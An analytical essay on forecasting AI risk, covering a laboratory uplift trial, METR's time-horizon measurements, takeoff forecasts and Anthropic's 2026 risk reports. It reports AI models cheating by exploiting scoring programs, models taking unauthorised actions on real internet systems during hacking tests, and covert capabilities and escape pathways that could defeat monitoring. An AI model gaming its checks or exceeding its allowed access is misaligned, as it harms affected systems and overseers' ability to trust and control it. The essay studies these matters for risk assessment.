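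Most also expected AI to become more useful. Their median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

### The ten-point rise in Righetti's model

Righetti's AI scenario raises L, the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work, from 1% to 11%. Both intervals for the trial's main result lie below 10 percentage points, so a rise that large looks unlikely for AI models of mid-2025.

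However, the trial did not measure L itself. Righetti had in mind a three-month trial in which graduates would have to make influenza virus from start to finish. Active Site's participants did separate, partly simplified tasks with a virus that is easier to make and cannot reproduce on its own. This probably explains why 6.6% of them succeeded without AI, whereas Righetti assumed 1%. The ready-made laboratory is less of a problem for the comparison, because L applies to an attacker who already has the equipment, and Righetti counts the difficulty of getting it under a different parameter.

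The trial also lasted only eight weeks, so it couldn't measure how AI affects people who work for six months or more. The median respondent to the earlier survey gave science graduates without AI a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. By Righetti's calculation, about 85% of the expected successes came from people who would keep going for at least six months.

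A forecaster who still wants to use the result has to decide how to apply it from easier tasks to harder ones. If AI raises success from 6.6% to 8.6%, the effect can be treated as a gain of 2 percentage points or as a 1.3-fold increase. Applied to Righetti's 1% for science graduates, the 2-point gain would triple the number who are capable, while the 1.3-fold increase would raise it by about 30%. The table below shows both calculations, starting from his figure of 0.15% a year without AI. In the last column, the gains for PhDs and for people without degrees shrink in the same proportion as the gain for science graduates. The number of people willing to try stays the same throughout because the trial did not measure it.

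| Rise in the trial's success rate | Ratio to the rate without AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic if the ratio carries over | Yearly chance if the points carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 2 points (close to the pooled estimate) | 1.3 | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| 6 points (top of the simple interval) | 1.9 | 0.29% | 0.47% |
| 9 points (top of the pooled estimate's interval) | 2.4 | 0.36% | 0.63% |
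| 10 points (Righetti's assumption) | 2.5 | 0.39% | 0.68% |

Righetti's own AI scenario comes to 1.13% because it also has more people trying.

The pooled estimate implies that mid-2025 AI raises the risk by between a third and two-thirds, compared with the sevenfold increase Righetti estimated. But the top of its interval still allows a fourfold increase if the difference in percentage points carries over. Carrying over the ratio seems better, because someone who fails at several stages of a hard project won't succeed just because AI helps with one of them. However, making influenza involves more stages than the trial did, and a small advantage at each could compound into a ratio larger than 1.3. The trial has narrowed the uncertainty in this input, but the choice of how to carry the result over now adds uncertainty nearly as large as the measured effect.

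### Much larger effects on a screen

A computer-based study from the same month as the trial's results reached a very different figure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with little biology experience to answer questions and do programming tasks from eight benchmarks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The paper reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

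That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score was 28% with AI and 5% without. Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison, though the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The laboratory results look modest on the same scale, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 for cell culture, where AI helped most clearly, and 0.8 for the three core tasks. Better models can't explain the gap between the two studies, because both used the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

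A likelier explanation is that AI can answer a written question by itself, whereas in a laboratory a person still has to keep the cells alive. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often scored higher than beginners who had their help, so a participant could do well by copying the answer. The one benchmark on which AI did not help beginners also fits this explanation, because everyone in that task received the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to find. However, Zhang and colleagues also report a missing instruction and some refusals by the AI models, which could have contributed to that result.

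Righetti's model gives an epidemic risk of more than 0.5% a year if L is set to the computer-based ratio of 3.5, and 0.2% if L is set to the laboratory ratio of 1.3. The laboratory ratio is clearly the better choice for L, even with its wide interval, because L concerns whether people can do the work. The computer-based ratio would suit a parameter that concerns planning or finding information.

The experts gave their 0.4% estimate on the assumption that safeguards work and that the law requires screening of DNA orders. Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' restrictions. They conclude that these restrictions barely hinder misuse. The evidence is indirect, since participants who never mentioned a refusal may not have asked anything that would trigger one. Even so, a forecaster can't apply the 0.4%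 just because AI companies have safeguards of some kind.

### How long a trial result lasts

According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received two new models, GPT-5 in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The published result therefore averages over models that participants had used for very different lengths of time.

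Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, 180 days after the last session. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide to real-world effects. With the same delay, each result would be about six months old when published and a year old when the next one replaced it. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing an extra AI model adds little to it. METR also suggests a rolling trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear.

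The 6.6% success rate without AI should remain useful for several years because it depends on websites, videos and the difficulty of the tasks, which change slowly. Experts had disagreed widely about this rate before the trial. The measured effect of AI will become outdated much sooner, mostly by being too low, because newer models should help at least as much and people are learning to use them better. METR adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful, so even a trial with the latest model could understate how much that model will help later. By October 2026, a careful forecaster would keep the 6.6% but treat the ratio of 1.3 as more likely too low than too high.

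It is unknown how much too low the estimate is, because no laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. Anthropic did test biologists with doctorates that year, but on written plans. Those with AI scored 64%, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, and even the best plans were not fully workable. Because the test measured experts' written plans, it can't be used to update an estimate of how beginners perform in a laboratory.

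The forecasts for a repeat are a poor substitute. After learning the 2025 result, the middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat between 6% and 7.5%. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would spread the results of 77-person groups from about 1% to 13%. Forecasters' recent errors also make such close agreement hard to justify. In one survey, most expected AI to take five more years to pass a test it had already passed, and in the next, they expected five times as many successes with AI as there were.

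Repeating the trial at the same size would detect a large change but miss a gradual one. If the true effect had grown to 15 points, the repeat would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting it. Confirming a rise of 2 points would take about 2,000 people in each group. Unless analysts pooled the results, a series of small trials could therefore find no significant effect several times in a row while the benefit from AI slowly grew.

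METR's schedule also assumes that developers can respond if a trial shows that a model helps attackers more than expected. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one that people have already downloaded. Safeguards take months to develop, so METR wants companies to have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

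## METR's time horizons and the forecasts built on them

METR can test a new AI model on its software tasks in a week or two, whereas the laboratory trial took more than a year to set up and run. METR reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans if the model has a stated probability, usually 50%, of completing it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Forecasters extend the trend in these horizons to predict when AI will automate software engineering or AI research, and some of the best-known warnings about losing control of AI start from those dates.

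The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and an AI model that can do a task that takes a person 12 hours usually finishes it several times faster. The horizon applies only to tasks like METR's, which mostly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR tested AI models on operating a computer by sight, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### From 228 tasks to one figure

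METR uses 228 tasks, which fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that times of 2 and 8 hours average to 4. Where it had no usable time, mostly for long tasks, a researcher estimated one. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take at least eight hours.

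Each AI model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The two numbers fitted for each AI model, the horizon h and the slope β, are the values that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which for Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. This ratio implies a shallow slope of about 0.6. The curve gives Opus 4.6 a 98% chance on a one-minute task, 74% on a two-hour task, and 37% on a 30-hour task.

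METR calculates the interval around h by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.6, this range is 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR has warned that the result is extremely noisy, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

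Resampling shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. It treats the human times as exact and the logistic curve as correct, so the interval doesn't account for errors in either. The upper end of the interval is more than twice as long as the longest task, so it depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

### Why the strongest models are the hardest to measure

METR estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, and it needs both shorter and longer tasks to do so. Opus 4.6 succeeds so often that few of METR's tasks are longer than that length, the same problem Cybench had. The shorter tasks therefore largely determine the slope of the fitted curve, and the slope determines where the curve falls to 50%.

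This means that failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's time horizon. If the curve puts the chance of success on a task at 99.9%, a failure counts ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure on a 50% task. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were better, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

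A mistake in METR's procedure had the same effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes (regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, the penalty had tended to make the horizon too short. A small change in slope can move a strong model's 50% horizon by hours. If Opus 4.6's curve passes through 80% success at 70 minutes, lowering the slope from 0.6 to 0.55 moves its 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 14.5.

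METR has also tried other reasonable choices. Its 11 hours 59 minutes already includes the correction of March.

| Change to the method | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A different curve | Up to 35% lower | About 8 h 20 min with one slope for all AI models |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5 to 10% | 7 h 11 min |
| No task longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower | Between 10 and 11 hours |
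| Adjustment for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks and adjusted human times | Not reported | 5 h 20 min |

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing family. The logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models did best, which is a fair reason to prefer its estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes to the official figure.

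The private-task result is the most surprising. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, even by accident. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the tasks that affected the result. Most of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in at most half its attempts, while Opus 4.6 nearly always succeeded. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

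### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. Even random errors distort the top of the range, because the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates. Capping every task at eight hours is a crude way to limit this distortion.

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", is more ambitious. An analyst cannot remove the errors from the data but can add more and see what happens. METR multiplied the task lengths by random errors, fitted the curve again, and did this 200 times for each of several amounts of added error. It then fitted a trend:

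horizon with added error / observed horizon = e^(bλ)

Here λ is the amount of added error, where 1 equals the amount METR thinks the data already contain, and b is the rate at which the horizon changes with λ. For Opus 4.6, the trend implies that raising λ by 1 multiplies the horizon by about 1.57. Setting λ to −1 removes the error already in the data, which divides the horizon by 1.57 and gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

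The weakness is that nobody can observe what happens when error is removed rather than added. The simulations also varied widely. Adding about as much error as already exists sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, so METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizon, but some other omissions probably make it too low. METR ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

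### When the AI model cheats

AI models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff search for such attempts, review them by hand and correct the scores. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust.

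Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the AI model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The two larger figures are also far above 16 hours, and METR had considered measurements above that level unreliable since May. Depending on the figure used, a forecaster waiting for AI to manage a month of work (167 hours by METR's definition) could conclude that this was almost four doublings away or had already happened.

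### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the wait until they reach a target is:

days = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A time horizon has to double about 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to 167. METR put the doubling time at 88.6 days for AI models released since 2024, 130.8 days for those since 2023, and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. It calculated these figures before correcting the regularization error. The correction shortens the newest horizons by at most a third of a doubling, so it should lengthen the doubling times only slightly.

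| Starting horizon | Days at 88.6 per doubling | Days at 130.8 | Days at 196.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 119 | 175 | 263 |
| 11 h 59 min | 337 | 497 | 747 |
| 7 h 11 min (private tasks only) | 402 | 594 | 892 |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 441 | 651 | 978 |

Counting from early February 2026, the second row gives dates of January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028. Dropping the public tasks cuts the starting horizon by 40% but delays these dates by only 65, 97 or 145 days. An error in the starting horizon changes the number of doublings needed by a fixed amount, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally.

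The starting horizon still matters. At 130.8 days per doubling, moving from the top of its interval to the bottom delays the date by 476 days, more than the 410 days between the fastest and slowest growth rates in the second row. The individual corrections shift the date by little in comparison.

One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, also considers the growth rate more important than any one model's horizon. Many errors in the horizons cancel out of the growth rate. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is double the true value, every horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time is unaffected. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

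Errors that affect only long tasks change the estimated doubling time. Horizons rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in roughly a year, which is a doubling every 102 days. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks and the short ones are right, horizons rose only to 6 hours, a doubling every 141 days. This is hard to rule out because METR has human times for so few long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests a related bias, that stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which outsiders could not test without more data from METR.

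New tasks can change the estimated growth rate too. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. For a forecaster starting from a 12-hour horizon, the shorter doubling time alone makes the forecast date for a month-long horizon 131 days earlier, a bigger shift than the 97 days that dropping the public tasks adds. METR thought the new suite was better, but acknowledged that its tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

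### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast on 14 January 2026 that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, although she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

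She had started from Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a time horizon of roughly five hours. Growth from there to 24 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every 178 days, and even her 80th percentile implies one every 134 days. She had considered that growth might have sped up, but adjusted only slightly from the long-run trend. Later in January, METR published a doubling time of 88.6 days for the period since 2024, which would have given about 115 hours by the end of 2026. So most of her error came from the growth rate, and no plausible correction to the starting horizon would have fixed it.

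Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and relied more on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once. That is a sensible response to a noisy estimate, because the count does not depend on the shape of a fitted curve.

Her probability that AI would take over all AI research and development by the end of 2026 did not rise with the horizon. In January she put it at 10%. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it was about right. She expected such a takeover to require research judgment and creativity. AI still seemed worse than people at both, and METR's tasks hardly test them. A forecast can stay the same after one input increases fourfold if the forecaster thinks something else is the main obstacle.

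### Longer tasks in November

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a human about a work week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

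These second-hand figures allow only a rough test of the earlier trends, because the tasks have changed and "about a work week" is a round number. OpenAI began to release Astra about 210 days after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the three doubling times predict horizons of about 62, 37 and 25 hours for that date. A work week of 40 hours is closest to the middle prediction, which uses the 130.8-day doubling time, and it matches Cotra's original 80th percentile. The test still counts against the top of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, because even the slowest trend would have risen from there to more than 130 hours by Astra's release.

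AI models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Cotra had named this kind of skill as an obstacle to automating research.

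### When each doubling is faster than the last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Its forecasts also use METR's horizons, but allow doublings to speed up. If each doubling takes r times as long as the previous one, and the first takes D days, then n doublings take:

D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

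Suppose that full automation of coding needs a horizon 1,000 times as long as Opus 4.6's, which is about ten doublings. With D at 131 days, this takes 3.6 years if every doubling takes the same time. It takes 2.3 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9), and 5.7 years if each takes 10% more (r = 1.1). When r is 0.9, even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than ten times D in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in about 3.6 years.

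In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the project's earlier timelines model for relying on curves of this kind, arguing that they had little evidence behind them and led to superhuman coding within a few years almost regardless of the starting horizon. With r at 0.9, the forecast in the example also depends little on the starting horizon, its main measured input. If Opus 4.6's horizon had been a million times shorter, at 43 milliseconds, the wait would be only about 13 months longer, compared with seven years longer at a constant rate.

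Eli Lifland, a co-author of the earlier model, replied that some of the criticisms were right but defended faster-than-exponential growth. The main argument for it is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never produces. The METR author quoted above thinks this is a good argument but warns that there is little data on how fast the doubling time will shorten. According to METR, changing that one parameter in the project's newer model can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. By comparison, dropping the public tasks from METR's suite moves the predicted date of a month-long horizon by less than five months.

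### Which revisions were data

The AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* on December 31, 2025. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the delay came from the group now expecting AI to speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding.

The AI Futures Project then moved its forecast dates earlier in its April 2026 update. By then it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. That estimate drew on data, but it also depended on the choice of years to fit. In the next update, the project moved its dates slightly earlier again but also changed its model, so the effects of data and assumptions are hard to separate.

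The largest piece of new data came on 5 November 2026, after METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They found that Anthropic's AI models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. These findings bear directly on the assumption the AI Futures Project had lowered a year earlier. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

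A measurement had replaced a guess, but outsiders could not check much of it because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that this evidence could help competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but other kinds of spending could have.

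Some of the change in opinion also came from correcting old expectations. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic had reported at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's findings. Forecasters who believed Anthropic's report had less reason to move their dates in November.

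METR has since tried to measure more directly how much AI helps researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Forecasters can use this result without first converting a time horizon into research speed, but it comes from a pilot with a single task.

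### Tests and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam thinks forecasters are extrapolating the wrong quantity. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, AI models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The equivalent at Google was 9 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's tests give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

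A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast dates by about a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam also found a more serious problem, which is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the gap will widen, and adding a fixed delay will not correct for it.

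Part of the gap is unsurprising. The people METR timed had never seen the tasks before, and an expert who knows the codebase might finish up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, a limitation Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six AI models, including two that lead its general capabilities index, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

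Naam's figures cover only a few months and depend on how each company judges success, so they cannot yet replace METR's trend. But they should carry considerable weight in forecasts of research automation, because they come from research work. METR's horizons are better evidence about self-contained software tasks.

### What a date leaves out

A correct date for automated research would be only one input to a forecast of harm. In Carlsmith's estimate, the risk of catastrophe rises only from 5.1% to 7.9% if capable enough AI is certain to become possible. A forecaster who knew the date would still have to estimate whether people could stop a power-seeking system, or how many attackers would use AI.

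Forecasters who agree about dates can therefore disagree widely about risk, and no measurement of time horizons would settle their disagreement. In a made-up example, two forecasters each give a 40% chance that AI automates its own research in 2027. One thinks this would lead to a catastrophe one time in 20, and the other thinks one time in two. Their estimates of the risk from this route are then 2% and 20%.

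In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He separately considers it realistic but unlikely that people lose control over the future that year. He has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. If he is right, an earlier date also makes catastrophe more likely once the capability exists, because people have had less time to prepare. A forecaster who moves the date from 2030 to 2027 without changing any other input is therefore assuming that three more years of preparation would not affect the risk.

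## Developers' risk ratings before and after the incidents of 2026

Developers also forecast the risk from their own models, usually in words. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models as "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". Also in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability on the company's scale. Verbal ratings depend on their inputs as much as numerical forecasts do, and some of Anthropic's inputs turned out to be wrong that summer.

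### From claims to a rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic sets out its reasoning more formally for misalignment than for the other two topics.

Anthropic calls a model misaligned when it performs a computation that could affect its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. The rating covers deliberate harm with catastrophic results through eight pathways, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping from the company's computers.

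The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm to expect after safeguards have done their work:

risk = sum over kinds of misalignment of (chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop)

There are three kinds of misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists. The other two are unknown. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

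| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about chance or harm | Would safeguards limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Evidence about the models' propensity to misbehave comes from earlier models, the training process and tests before release. For safeguards, Anthropic relies on security measures and automated monitoring of what its models do inside the company. The ratings "very low" and "low" therefore describe how much harm to expect, and a model that often misbehaves in small ways can still be rated "very low".

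Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are the skills needed to pursue a hidden aim without leaving traces in their written reasoning or actions. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Even a small chance that the models have strong covert capabilities can account for most of the estimated risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose that chance is 5%. If the models lack these capabilities, there is a 1% chance of hidden pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would miss 40% of the harm. If they have them, the chance of misalignment is 20%, and safeguards would miss 90%. Multiplying the two figures in each case gives 0.4% without the capabilities and 18% with them, for a weighted average of 1.3%. That average is about three times the figure for the likely case because the unlikely case contributes 70% of it.

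thezvi points out another problem with the total. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment that somebody builds into a model on purpose as "low". A sum can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if that risk belongs in the total and the words mean the same thing throughout, the overall rating could never have been "very low".

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Webull reports that the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain.

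thezvi quotes Anthropic as calling this "an abundance of caution", but its own definition of risk already requires something like it. Expected harm is a mean, which rises as the range widens, so a forecaster who loses confidence in the evidence should raise it even if the best guess stays the same.

Anthropic names four things that could change its conclusion:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
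- Capabilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Each could make the true risk higher than the estimate.

The rating scale is coarse. In April Anthropic had rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because "very low" alone would have shown no change. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it judged tolerable for that model but not for much more capable ones. The step in August therefore followed an earlier increase within the "very low" category.

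Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the corresponding threat "sabotage" in its February edition and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August, so some of the difference between the two ratings could come from what each one covers.

### Incidents found in old records

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake in another organisation's test environment. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

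According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, and Anthropic found the three incidents only later, when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. The formula for sparse counts used earlier multiplies the estimated rate by seven when the count goes from zero to three in that many trials, but Anthropic never had a true count of zero because it had not searched those records for such events. Without that search, the records could not support an upper bound on the rate.

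The late discovery also bears on the claims about safeguards. If monitoring had an independent 90% chance of catching each incident, it would miss all three one time in a thousand. With a 63% chance, it would miss all three about one time in twenty. The calculation favors the critics, because the three incidents had a common cause and happened in an outside test environment, while Anthropic's claims rest mainly on monitoring inside the company. Still, thezvi reasonably asks whether Anthropic would notice something worse.

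How far the incidents should move the forecast depends on their cause. If the cause was only a configuration mistake, fixing it removes most of the danger. If the models were also willing to do harm to finish a task, another such mistake could end the same way. Anthropic has described the cause in both ways. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints in which the critic Nathan Calvin says the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later backed away from that account. On 31 August, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task.

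The second account fits the evidence better. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so accidental access can't have caused those actions.

Anthropic says it had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The incidents therefore mainly showed that a known propensity could lead to real intrusions, and that these could go unnoticed for months.

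### A safeguard that was off

Anthropic revised a second rating because it had wrongly believed a safeguard was working. Its filters are supposed to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were off for about eleven months from May 2025 on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The setting that turned them off also stopped them from logging alerts, so the logs showed no sign of a problem.

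The gap affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff. All but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People then read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of exchanges that might have served either a harmful or an innocent purpose.

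Anthropic raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", although the search found no clear harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) specifies that the change applied to non-novel weapons and describes it as a quiet correction of the past rating.

Two inputs had changed. The filters would not have stopped any harmful requests from these contractors, and many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant. Anthropic also concluded that other, undiscovered problems of the same kind had become more likely. Allowing for such problems is sensible, although nobody can say how large the allowance should be.

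### Outside review and faster research

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of the misalignment rating. According to thezvi's summary, METR questions the method but agrees that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and none of the conclusions changed during the publication process.

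The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the claims supported the rating, but could not search the company's records for another unnoticed incident. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the reasoning than for the inputs.

Anthropic gave wider access to a copy of its own model Claude Mythos 5, which reviewed the section in 24 minutes using many internal Slack channels, confidential documents and source code. Clubic reports that the model called the section honest and broadly accurate but found one passage too reassuring, because a mechanism for keeping certain alignment research out of training data had failed several times. That criticism is specific and checkable, but the review is weak evidence about the overall risk because Mythos 5 was one of the models whose trustworthiness was in doubt.

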